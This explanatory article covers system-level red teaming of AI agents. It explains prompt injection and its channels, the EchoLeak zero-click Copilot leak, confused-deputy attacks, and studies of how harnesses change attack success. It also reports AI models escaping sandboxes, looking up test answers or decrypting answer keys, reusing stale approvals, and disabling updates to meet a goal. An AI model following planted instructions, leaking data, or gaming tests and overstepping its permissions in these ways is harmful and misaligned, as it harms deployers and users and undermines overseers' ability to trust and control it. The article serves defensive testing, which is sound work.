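# System-Level Red Teaming of Deployed AI Agents

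## Agent stacks, red teaming and the terms used

System-level red teaming is adversarial testing of a whole AI agent deployment. An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, running inside software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, changing a database or paying an invoice. Testers judge the deployment by its actions as well as by the text the model writes. Model-level red teaming is more common and tests how a model responds to attacks, apart from any particular deployment.

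An agent stack is everything that makes a deployed agent work: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it instructions and carries out its tool calls), the tools, the permissions, the memory, any other agents, and the people around it. Published lists of the parts vary. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists a model, a harness, tools and an environment. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries, including ASD's ACSC in Australia and CISA in the United States, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The definition in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, requires only a generative model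 and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. None of these lists includes people, but a test of the whole deployment has to include them.

### One request through the stack

In an invented example, a company that sells kitchen equipment uses an AI assistant in its customer service office. The assistant can read the office's mail, look up customer records, and issue refunds once a supervisor has approved them. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work on its own data, accounts and customers. It bought access to the model from a developer.

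A clerk types an instruction: deal with the message from the customer whose kettle arrived broken. The harness puts that sentence together with the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool and any stored notes, and passes all of it to the model as one long text. (Some writers use the word more broadly. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) the tools themselves belong to the harness.)

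The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself. Here the model requests the mail tool. The harness recognises the request, fetches the customer's message and adds it to the running text. The model then runs again and requests an order lookup. Anthropic describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the agent finishes the task or needs human input.

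When the lookup reaches the customer database, the database checks the permissions of the assistant's account. Permissions are what an agent's accounts and credentials allow it to do, regardless of what anyone asked it to do. If the company gave the assistant an account that can read every customer's record, the check passes for every customer, including those with no connection to the kettle.

The order is genuine, and the model outputs a request to refund £40. The harness holds the request and shows a supervisor the amount, the customer and the stated reason. The supervisor clicks "approve", which generates an approval number. The refund service checks that the assistant's account may issue refunds and that the request carries an approval number, then pays the customer. The payment is the effect, the part that a chatbot on its own lacks. NIST limits its enquiry to agent systems that can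 make persistent changes outside themselves.

Last, the assistant stores a note that this type of kettle tends to arrive broken. Memory is information that the agent stores and reads back in later sessions, so the note will be part of the model's input when a different customer writes in next week. A bigger company might have one agent for the mail and another for the refunds. It would then also need orchestration, the logic that divides work among agents and passes messages between them.

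Much of this is ordinary software, and it can fail even when the model behaves well. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners describes a hypothetical case similar to the kettle company's. An agent sorts support tickets, and the organisation has given a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions it stored earlier, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. No step depends on the model writing something it shouldn't, so testing the model's answers would not have found the problem.

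### From war games to AI

The name "red team" comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency applied the practice to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators imitated attackers to find weaknesses in classified systems. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, security red teams expanded their work to include physical entry and the deception of staff. Meanwhile, the US Army used the same name at Fort Leavenworth for teaching people how to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

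According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Nine months later, it was the name of a public contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account of the event, describes participants trying to make the models produce undesirable outputs or otherwise fail. The organisers' announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists 2,244 participants and eight model suppliers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

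The organisers' later summary, in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), covers over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story. According to the summary, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with additional safety layers around it. The conversations weren't labelled by vendor, so a reader of the data can't tell whether a refusal came from a model or from a filter in front of it.

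The 2024 contest was stricter. Participants tested a single model against its published documentation and had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, whereas one bad output had been enough the year before, but they still did this by typing prompts. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose staff attended both events, concluded that "AI red-teaming" had mostly come to mean testing by prompt and implicitly excluded attacks on the software around a model.

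People in the field still use the term in both ways. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), participants with a security outlook described imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems, while employees of technology companies described assessing a system's responses and the human factors around them. One employee, at a social media platform, worked from a predetermined list of keywords. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a finding that red teaming of generative AI remains fragmented and lacks standard methods. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on the subject. Its scope begins with definitions and terminology.

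Majumdar and colleagues distinguish "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the system. The macro level covers seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the idea stage, the red team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all. System-level red teaming, in the sense of attacking a whole agent stack, is narrower than macro-level red teaming but much broader than prompting a model.

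### Red team exercise, penetration test, benchmark, audit

Companies use all four words when they describe how they tested an agent, and the words promise different things.

| | Who does it | What is in scope | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team exercise | A team playing the adversary, in-house or hired | An organisation's work, people and systems | An account of what the team achieved and how the defences held up |
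| Penetration test | Authorised assessors working to agreed rules | A chosen application, system or network | Confirmed weaknesses, the route in, and suggested repairs |
| Benchmark | Anyone with the tasks and the scoring method | A fixed set of tasks | A score |
| Audit | An internal or outside examiner | The requirements of a law, standard or policy | A judgement on whether the system meets them |

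NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* broadly, as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses the organisation as well as its systems. At the kettle company, a red team might use the mailbox, the database or the supervisor to obtain a refund that nobody is owed.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope, and a report of how it was done. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) divides it into four phases. In planning, the testers and management agree on the rules, goals and permission before any testing begins. In discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare it with known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those vulnerabilities,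 and they often return to discovery with what they learn. In reporting, they describe the weaknesses and how to fix them. Most penetration testers look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any one of them would. This approach suits agent stacks, where a tool that looks harmless and a permission that is slightly too broad may do damage only in combination.

Penetration testing and red teaming overlap. The same guide allows penetration testers to deceive staff and to measure how well defenders notice an attack, both of which many people would call red teaming. It also warns that a penetration test can damage the systems under test, which matters when the system can pay out money.

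*Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines a benchmark as a publicly available collection of datasets and performance metrics that serves as a standard point of comparison. A benchmark could show how often the kettle company's model follows instructions planted in a standard set of messages, but it would not cover the company's own refund service. An audit compares a system with a "normative framework", such as a company rule that every refund must have a named approver. A system can pass that audit even if the approver accepts every refund without reading the request.

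Automation has made red teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* describes automated red teaming as a process in which an attack model generates inputs, the target responds, and a judge model evaluates the responses. The output is often an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, which closely resembles a benchmark score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes this blurring and examines the conditions under which such rates can be treated as measurements of a system's safety.

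All four can contribute to assurance, which means having evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and someone answerable for that evidence. None of them amounts to assurance alone. For example, if a red team tries for two weeks to get a refund and fails, that is evidence about that team and those two weeks, and somebody still has to decide whether it is enough.

### Prompt injection

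The harness gives the model the clerk's instruction and the customer's message in the same text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by getting their own instructions into that text, and the model acts on them.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an attacker could write to the kettle company as a customer and include instructions for the assistant. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the clerk does nothing unusual. Web pages, attached files and the results of tool calls can also carry such instructions. Checking that a tool is safe does not ensure that the text it returns is safe. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to a code-sharing site that passes malware checks and still loads a poisoned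 file.

Direct prompt injection arrives through the user's own channel. The user may be the attacker or an honest person tricked into entering the attacker's prompt. In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher used an email to trick an employee into starting the company's coding agent with a prompt the researcher had written. The agent sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and here the user had entered the request. Only limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

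The harm an injection can do depends on the rest of the stack. An agent that only summarises mail might produce a misleading summary. The kettle company's assistant can access customer records, and can also access money if the supervisor is careless. Anthropic therefore advises customers to think about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent, and does not present the model's resistance to injection as a guarantee.

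### Three sources of failure

A refund can also go wrong without an attacker. Anthropic sorts the security risks of its agents into external attackers, user misuse and model misbehaviour, and counts both carelessness and malice as misuse. For testing, it makes sense to treat honest mistakes separately, because a malicious employee is also an attacker.

Suppose the kettle company refunds the wrong person. An outside attacker may have planted instructions in a message, or the clerk may have pasted in the wrong order number and the assistant followed the request. The third possibility is that the assistant pursued its task by means nobody authorised. For example, the clerk has asked for an empty queue by five o'clock, the supervisor has gone home, and the assistant attaches an old approval number to a new refund. If the refund service checks only that a number is present, the payment goes through.

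That last kind of failure has happened in practice. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach) to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were running on in order to decrypt its answer key. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The usual term for satisfying the letter of a goal against its intention is specification gaming. The joint guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. NIST lists the risk separately from adversarial attacks, as harm from "uncompromised models".

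Each source needs its own kind of test. To find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, the tester plays the adversary. To find out what happens when users make mistakes, the tester must give the agent the kind of vague, hurried or mistaken requests that people make in real offices. Agents tend to use unauthorised means when an obstacle blocks a legitimate task and a shortcut is available, so a test for this doesn't need hostile input. A team that only plays the attacker will miss many problems of the last two kinds.

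Some defences work against all three. Anthropic points out that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be extracted from it, whether the attempt comes from a user, an attacker or the model's own search for a way through. Training and instructions, by contrast, change only what a model tends to do. It is harder to work out the cause afterwards. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The log would look the same after the clerk's typing error or the recycled approval number. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the text the model received before the call, which the harness may not have kept.

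## What testing the model alone shows and misses

A model-level test of the kettle company's assistant would leave out the mailbox, the customer database, the refund service and the supervisor. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) notes that the vast majority of safety benchmarks in research papers, outside evaluations and model cards (the documents developers publish with a new model) test a model on its own.

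### One round of model testing

Testers first choose which harms to test for. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) chose chemistry requests that ask how to make a compound more harmful. The intent of these requests is plain, and a useful answer requires knowledge of chemistry, so a grader can tell a harmful answer from an empty one. But the results are limited to the harms chosen, and a model that does well on these requests may still mishandle a customer's bank details.

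Testers then write the prompts, take them from a published set, or have another model generate them. Lee and colleagues took 50 prompts from an existing benchmark and gave each to the model in four ways: as written, through a scientific persona, reworded, and through an automated attacker that adapts each new attempt to the model's replies.

A language model's output varies from run to run, so the model may refuse a prompt once and answer it fully the next time. Lee and colleagues sent each prompt three times, except with the adaptive attacker, and counted the attack as successful if any of the three answers was harmful. Under this rule, one of their configurations had a success rate of 72%, although only half of the individual answers were harmful.

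Grading a model's answers is difficult. Lee and colleagues used three automated judges, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Searching the answers for the stock phrases of a refusal is simpler, but it can mislead because a model can fail to help without refusing. GPT-6-Luna openly refused only 46% of the plain requests, yet fewer than 3% of its answers were harmful. Gringras rescored a set of responses with a keyword method and found that it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

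The developer then has two main ways to deal with the failures found. One is to retrain the model on the failed prompts paired with better answers. The other is to add a filter, often a smaller model, that blocks certain inputs or outputs without changing the main model.

The testers then test the model again. They need new prompts, because a retrained model may have memorised the old ones, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because a model can appear safer by refusing too much. One of the test sets that Gringras used has 375 requests that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse. Majumdar and colleagues write that red teaming is merely performative unless an organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones.

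### The case for testing the model

Because the test requires only the model, testers can give several models the same prompts and compare the results. They can also compare models running inside agents if they keep everything else fixed. NIST has described a red-teaming competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They found at least one successful attack against every model, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

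Reco, a security vendor, ran 39 models inside one unchanged agent, using 11,125 adversarial evaluations, and found a more than twentyfold gap between the safest and least safe models. This is the vendor's own figure, and such a ratio can look dramatic when the lowest rate is close to zero, but it points in the same direction as the competition results. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues point out in *Breaking agent backbones* that agents entangle new weaknesses of language models with conventional security risks. Varying only the model also lets a tester separate the two to some extent.

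Fixing the model can also protect more products than fixing one deployment. Restricting the database account of the kettle company's assistant helps only that company, while retraining the model helps every product that adopts the new version, including those of small companies with no security staff. A filter on the developer's own service protects customers who use the model through that service, but somebody who downloads the model's weights and runs them elsewhere gets the training without the filter.

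The strongest argument for testing the model alone concerns harmful knowledge. If a model can explain how to make a compound more toxic, the explanation itself is harmful, even if the model has no mailbox or refund tool. Users could get that explanation through any deployment that shows them the model's free text, so it makes more sense for one developer to address the problem in the model than for thousands of deployers to attempt it separately.

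### The case that safety depends on the deployment

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about AI safety can't be answered without specifying the setting. Their main example is a phishing email, which may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A developer could make a model refuse all phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

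They make similar arguments about disinformation and biological weapons. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Someone planning to make a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology, and the hard parts, such as obtaining materials and culturing cells, happen outside the conversation. The biological example assumes that the dangerous information is easy to find anyway and that a model adds little to it. That assumption was based on the models of early 2024, and testers have to check it again with each generation.

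Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners, and that red teams should look for early signs of new attacker capabilities. They do not call model testing useless, and they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket claim in their title. It argues that some interventions make sense at the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them takes skill.

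The argument from missing context applies somewhat differently to agents, because they can look up facts that a chatbot can't. The kettle company's assistant, for example, can check whether a customer really bought a kettle. But an attacker can write part of what the assistant reads, so more context does not always lead to better judgement.

Majumdar and colleagues reach a similar position by looking at the history of red teaming. They describe micro-level tests, which look for a model's limits, edge cases and risks that exist before deployment. Macro-level tests include questions that arise only in use, such as whether an update can be rolled back safely and whether real users behave as the designers assumed. Citing Microsoft's account of testing 100 generative AI products, they note that many current approaches neglect how weaknesses might appear once a model is part of a production system.

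Majumdar and colleagues want findings to pass both ways between model testing and system testing. If a model test shows that the kettle company's model tends to obey instructions in invoices, the company should review what its refund tool permits. If the company finds that clerks paste whole email threads into the assistant, the model testers should add long threads to their prompts. Majumdar and colleagues offer an argument and a framework but no experiment, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may transfer badly to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

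### The same model in different harnesses

Experiments from 2026 tested the argument by holding the model fixed and changing the software around it. Lee and colleagues repeated their test of 50 chemistry requests on four GPT models inside five harnesses made for scientific work. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer to 2% of the plain requests. The rate was still 2% in a harness called STELLA, but rose to 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent.

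Putting a model inside a harness also greatly changed the adaptive attacker's success rate. Against GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% for the model alone to between 38% and 60% in a harness. Against GPT-5.2, however, the CACTUS harness lowered it from 56% to 36%. GPT-6-Luna, the newest model, held up best. Plain requests succeeded 2% to 4% of the time whether it was alone or in a harness, though the adaptive attacker's success rate still rose from 2% to between 8% and 30% in a harness.

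Some of these gaps may be overstated. Without the harness, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests after a simple rewording, so the adaptive attacker's 2% probably understates how often a determined person could get harmful answers from it. Lee and colleagues also ran the adaptive attack only once per configuration because of its cost. The result for plain requests is harder to dispute because the wording was identical with and without the harness.

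Nobody yet knows which part of a harness changes how often attacks succeed. When Lee and colleagues switched off STELLA's external tools, the adaptive attacker's success rate against GPT-5.5 went from 54% to 52%. Without memory, it was 56%. Something else, perhaps the harness's own instructions or its repeated calls to the model, seems to account for most of the harness's effect. Lee and colleagues warn that the parts are too closely connected for this kind of experiment to settle the question.

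Chemistry questions still test what an agent writes. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do, using 128 cases in which an agent does a legitimate job and meets a hostile instruction in something it handles, such as a web page, a configuration guide or a stored note. Each case ran three times in a fresh sandbox with mock services. Four models each ran on OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, which are harnesses for general-purpose agents. The table shows their attack success rates.

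| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded more than four times as often on OpenClaw as on Nanobot. In one case, the model released newly changed credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the same hostile request on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the harnesses differ in how they show the model where text came from and what the user has authorised. On all three harnesses, the most successful attacks targeted the harness's own set-up, which a bare model doesn't have. In these attacks, a hostile guide gets the agent to weaken a security setting during an otherwise authorised task.

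The table also shows that the choice of model made a bigger difference than the choice of harness. Averaged over the three harnesses, attack success ranged from 24% for MiniMax M3 to 67% for Kimi K2.6. Averaged over the four models, it ranged from 33% on Nanobot to 55% on OpenClaw. Kimi K2.6 had the highest attack success rate on every harness, and a buyer could have learned to be wary of it from a model-level ranking. But the buyer could not have learned from that ranking that GLM-5.2 was a good choice for Nanobot and a poor one for OpenClaw.

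*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect. It used 120 cases in mock workplaces, with hostile content in an email, a web page or a file of working instructions. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 40.0% of cases on OpenClaw, 45.8% on NemoClaw and 48.6% on Nanobot. Across five models on OpenClaw, the success rate ranged from 40% to 75%. Sonnet's shift of under nine points is modest for a benchmark of this size, but the most effective route for an attacker also changed, from instruction files on OpenClaw to email on Nanobot.

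The best evidence against a large harness effect comes from Gringras, who registered the main hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 responses. Six models answered four sets of safety questions directly and through three simple harnesses, which Gringras calls scaffolds. One let the model reason in a loop with small tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. These two each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The harness accounted for 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set.

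The third harness cut safe answers by 7.3 points because it split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and the multiple-choice options usually got lost. Changing a question from multiple choice to free text alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the question sets. The averages also hide opposite effects on different models. On questions that test whether a model merely agrees with its user, Claude Opus 4.6 did 17 points worse with this harness, while Llama 4 did 19 points better.

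Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal using only written answers. The tests included no planted instructions and no tools that reached outside systems. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that wrapping a model in a software harness makes its answers less safe in general. It has little bearing on whether the harness lets a hijacked agent send out a password. Gringras still concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

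TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes a comparison by Lasso Security, a cybersecurity firm. The firm built an autonomous attacking agent and ran it on two harnesses, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Five models each attempted 20 missions five times on each harness, for a total of 1,000 runs against simulated applications. This is vendor research, and because it varied the attacker's harness, it is better evidence about how to equip a red team than about how well a defended agent withstands attacks.

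*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude SDK, had nearly the same success overall. The choice of harness hardly mattered for Claude Sonnet 5, but Kimi K2.6 won 22 times on deepagents and only once on the Claude SDK, where its attacks stopped after an average of one turn. A translation layer between the SDK and other companies' models caused this compatibility fault, which had nothing to do with Kimi K2.6's values or training. Anyone who had tested Kimi K2.6 only on the Claude SDK would have concluded that it was a weak attacker.

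The attackers reached their models through a shared content filter. On four missions, it blocked around 20 of GPT-5.4's attempts when the model ran in the deepagents harness and none when it ran in the Claude SDK, because the two harnesses format their requests differently. A developer who tests a filter with bare prompts could miss the harness's effect on what gets blocked.

Some comparisons of harnesses also vary the model. *HarnessSafe (2026)* tests seven configurations on 328 cases and reports an attack success rate of 4.0% for Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-Sol and 13.4% for Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because both the harness and the model differ, the gap can't be attributed to either one. A second experiment in the paper varies the model but keeps the harness, Claude Code, fixed.

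### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* Security theatre means measures that look protective without protecting anyone. Majumdar and colleagues cite the paper for the complaint that the field has not agreed on the scope of AI red teaming, its structure or the criteria for judging it. Without that agreement, a company can announce that it has red-teamed a product without customers knowing what testing it did.

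The 2026 experiments partly address this, and their scope is explicit because each names both the model and the harness. Lee and colleagues used the bare model as a baseline, which separates weaknesses already in the model from those the harness introduced. Gringras fixed the main hypotheses before seeing any data. Bai and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with rule-based checks on attack success in 89.7% of 360 runs.

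Even these few studies use different criteria for a successful attack. Suppose an attack works in one run out of three. Lee and colleagues, under their rule for repeated prompts, would count the case as a success for the attacker. Wei and colleagues take the majority outcome and would count it as a failure. Bai and colleagues average all runs and would score it as one third. All three groups report the result as an attack success rate. The studies are also academic work on openly available harnesses, so a customer cannot learn from them how a company tested its own product.

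### Safe model, loose stack; weak model, tight stack

Safety depends on the system a model is deployed in, as well as on the model. Even if the kettle company's model never followed a planted instruction, its account could still read every customer's record, and anyone who stole the account's credentials could read those records without using the model.

Real models fall short of that ideal. In tests by Bai and colleagues, MiniMax M3 running on OpenClaw identified a concrete security risk in 97.9% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%. So in at least 29% of runs, the agent identified the risk and the attack still succeeded. A grader who read only the agent's text might have scored many of those runs well. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, but attacks that aimed to leak data succeeded 65% of the time.

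The opposite case is a poor model that can do almost nothing. *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a hypothetical system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". However clever or badly behaved the model is, the worst result is a wrong label. The kettle company could similarly limit its assistant to four standard replies. The assistant would then be very hard to misuse, but of little use to the clerk.

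Most useful agents need something in between, and the evidence there is encouraging but less clear-cut. *SafeHarness (2026)* added protections around an unchanged DeepSeek model and cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by 19 to 23 percentage points in three types of harness. *EvoSafeHarness (2026)* searches for protections to suit each model and task. One of its harnesses kept an adaptive attacker's success rate below 18% with 16 attempts per task. *EvoSafeHarness* also found that no fixed policy suited every field. With files, the protections had to track which folders a command would affect, and in finance they had to distinguish a trade from a transfer out of the account.

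Restrictions on an agent have to match the harm they are meant to prevent. NemoClaw, one of the three harnesses that Wei and colleagues compared, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox with limits on files and network traffic. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 still succeeded slightly more often there than on plain OpenClaw. In that benchmark, an attack could succeed by getting a false value into a draft email, which a limit on network traffic does not prevent.

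Limits on an agent's actions don't help when the harm is in the text it produces. A kettle company could remove its assistant's access to the refund tool, customer records and outgoing mail, and a clerk could still ask it how to make a compound more toxic. Whether the clerk got an answer would depend on the model's training and any filter on its output.

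## Testing tools and permissions

Removing a tool prevents every harm that requires it, but the kettle company bought its assistant to look up orders and pay refunds, so it has to keep the tools for those tasks. A tester therefore needs to find out what text written by other people could make the assistant do with those tools.

### The path from text to action

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) uses a bill payment as its example. An employee asks an agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill also contains an attacker's instruction to send money to a different account. A normal run has five actions: fetch the bill, extract the details, verify the account, start the transfer and confirm the payment. The attacker has one chance to place text in something the agent will read. After that, the attacker can't change the employee's request or intervene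 in the run.

The outside text first has to reach the model. The tester lists every source that an outsider can write to, which in Zhu and Yang's experiments included bank-statement text, email, calendar entries and web pages. It is a failure if outside text arrives through an unlisted source, or if the harness does not show the model where the text came from. Reading the text is not itself a failure, since the agent has to read a bill to pay it.

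The model then proposes a call, with a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The tester compares both with the employee's request. The call fails if the tool or any of the values follows the planted text instead of the request. Checking only the tool's name would miss a transfer to the attacker's account, because the employee did ask for a transfer. The model's output varies, so the tester has to repeat the run.

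Next, the harness either carries out the call or stops it. Companies often put their own controls here, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted recipients or a pause for human approval. The tester checks that each control works on every route to the tool, including retries and calls in an unusual format. A control fails if a call reaches the tool without passing it. It also fails if it blocks payment of a legitimate bill, because staff who can't pay suppliers may switch it off.

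A tester can check what the agent's account is allowed to do without running a model. The tester sends requests directly to the bank or database with the agent's credentials, and the service accepts or rejects each one. The same request should get the same result each time. If the service accepts a request that the agent's job never requires, the permissions are too broad, even if no model has yet made that request.

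Finally, the tester checks what changed outside the agent by looking directly at the ledger, outbox or database, because the agent's own report may be wrong. An unauthorised change is the obvious failure, but a change that the company can't trace or reverse is also a problem.

An attack that stops before the last step can still reveal a weakness. Zhu and Yang record each run as a sequence of the agent's observations and actions. They also list the tool calls that the attacker's goal would require and measure how far the agent got through them. Their red-teaming system, TrajRed, uses this partial progress to improve its next attempt. In a mock Slack workspace, TrajRed's attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automatic method.

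Zhu and Yang then used the risky paths they had found to build TrajGuard, a defence that monitors a run and intervenes when it starts to resemble one of those paths. TrajRed's success rate fell to 0.0%, and the agents could still do their ordinary work. TrajGuard learned from TrajRed's own attacks, so this result is weak evidence that it would stop a new kind of attack. However, it also cut the success rates of the other attack methods in the study to near zero. Zhu and Yang also warn that an attack's success rate may be low only because the agent is too weak to complete the steps.

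### The confused deputy

In the bill example, the attacker cannot access the company's bank account and relies on the agent's access. Security engineers call a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy". Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user named the billing file in that directory. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file.

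In Hardy's example, the compiler got its authority from the system and its instructions from the user. The computer checked only the authority, so the failure didn't require a stolen password. The problem is worse for an agent because it may act on any sentence it reads, while Hardy's user could supply only a file name. When the kettle company's database receives a query from the assistant's account, the query looks the same whether it came from the clerk's request or from a line in a customer's email.

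A test for the confused deputy problem needs two parties with different rights. For example, the tester writes in as one customer and asks about another customer's order. The assistant fails if its reply contains the second customer's details.

The usual solution is to base the permission on who is asking. While the clerk handles one customer's message, the harness could give the lookup tool a short-lived credential for only that customer's record. The database would then reject every other query, whatever the model had read. This works less well when the agent acts for an employee with broad read access, because an attacker can then use all of it.

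### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using the mail and files those workers can open. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. The flaw, which Aim Labs called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, the material the model receives to answer a question. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting planted instructions, and how the attack also got past a step that removes links from Copilot's output. Willison (2025) calls it an extended version of an attack seen in a dozen earlier products, in which private data is sent out inside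 a web address.

The main boundary that failed was inside the model's input, where a stranger's email could influence what Copilot did with the company's own documents. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation". Copilot could have passed a permissions test, because it needed no access beyond what the worker already had. A review of its tools might also have missed the problem, because the data left through the answer itself, which few people would list as a tool. Testing each defence separately could also have missed it, since the attack got past several in one run.

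Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Information Security Buzz reported that users didn't need to do anything. The public advisory followed in June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* points out that the default configuration had left customers exposed. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, has a dash in place of the affected version number, so customers couldn't confirm the fix by checking their version.

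### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should have only the access the job requires. The principle is harder to apply to an agent than to most programs because an agent's job changes with each request. A company that wants its assistant to handle any customer request will tend to give it access to everything it might need.

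A tester can compare the permissions the agent's account holds with the ones the agent used during a few weeks of normal work. Each unused permission should be removed unless there is a reason to keep it. The kettle company's assistant might need to read orders from the past two years, but it probably doesn't need to export the whole customer list.

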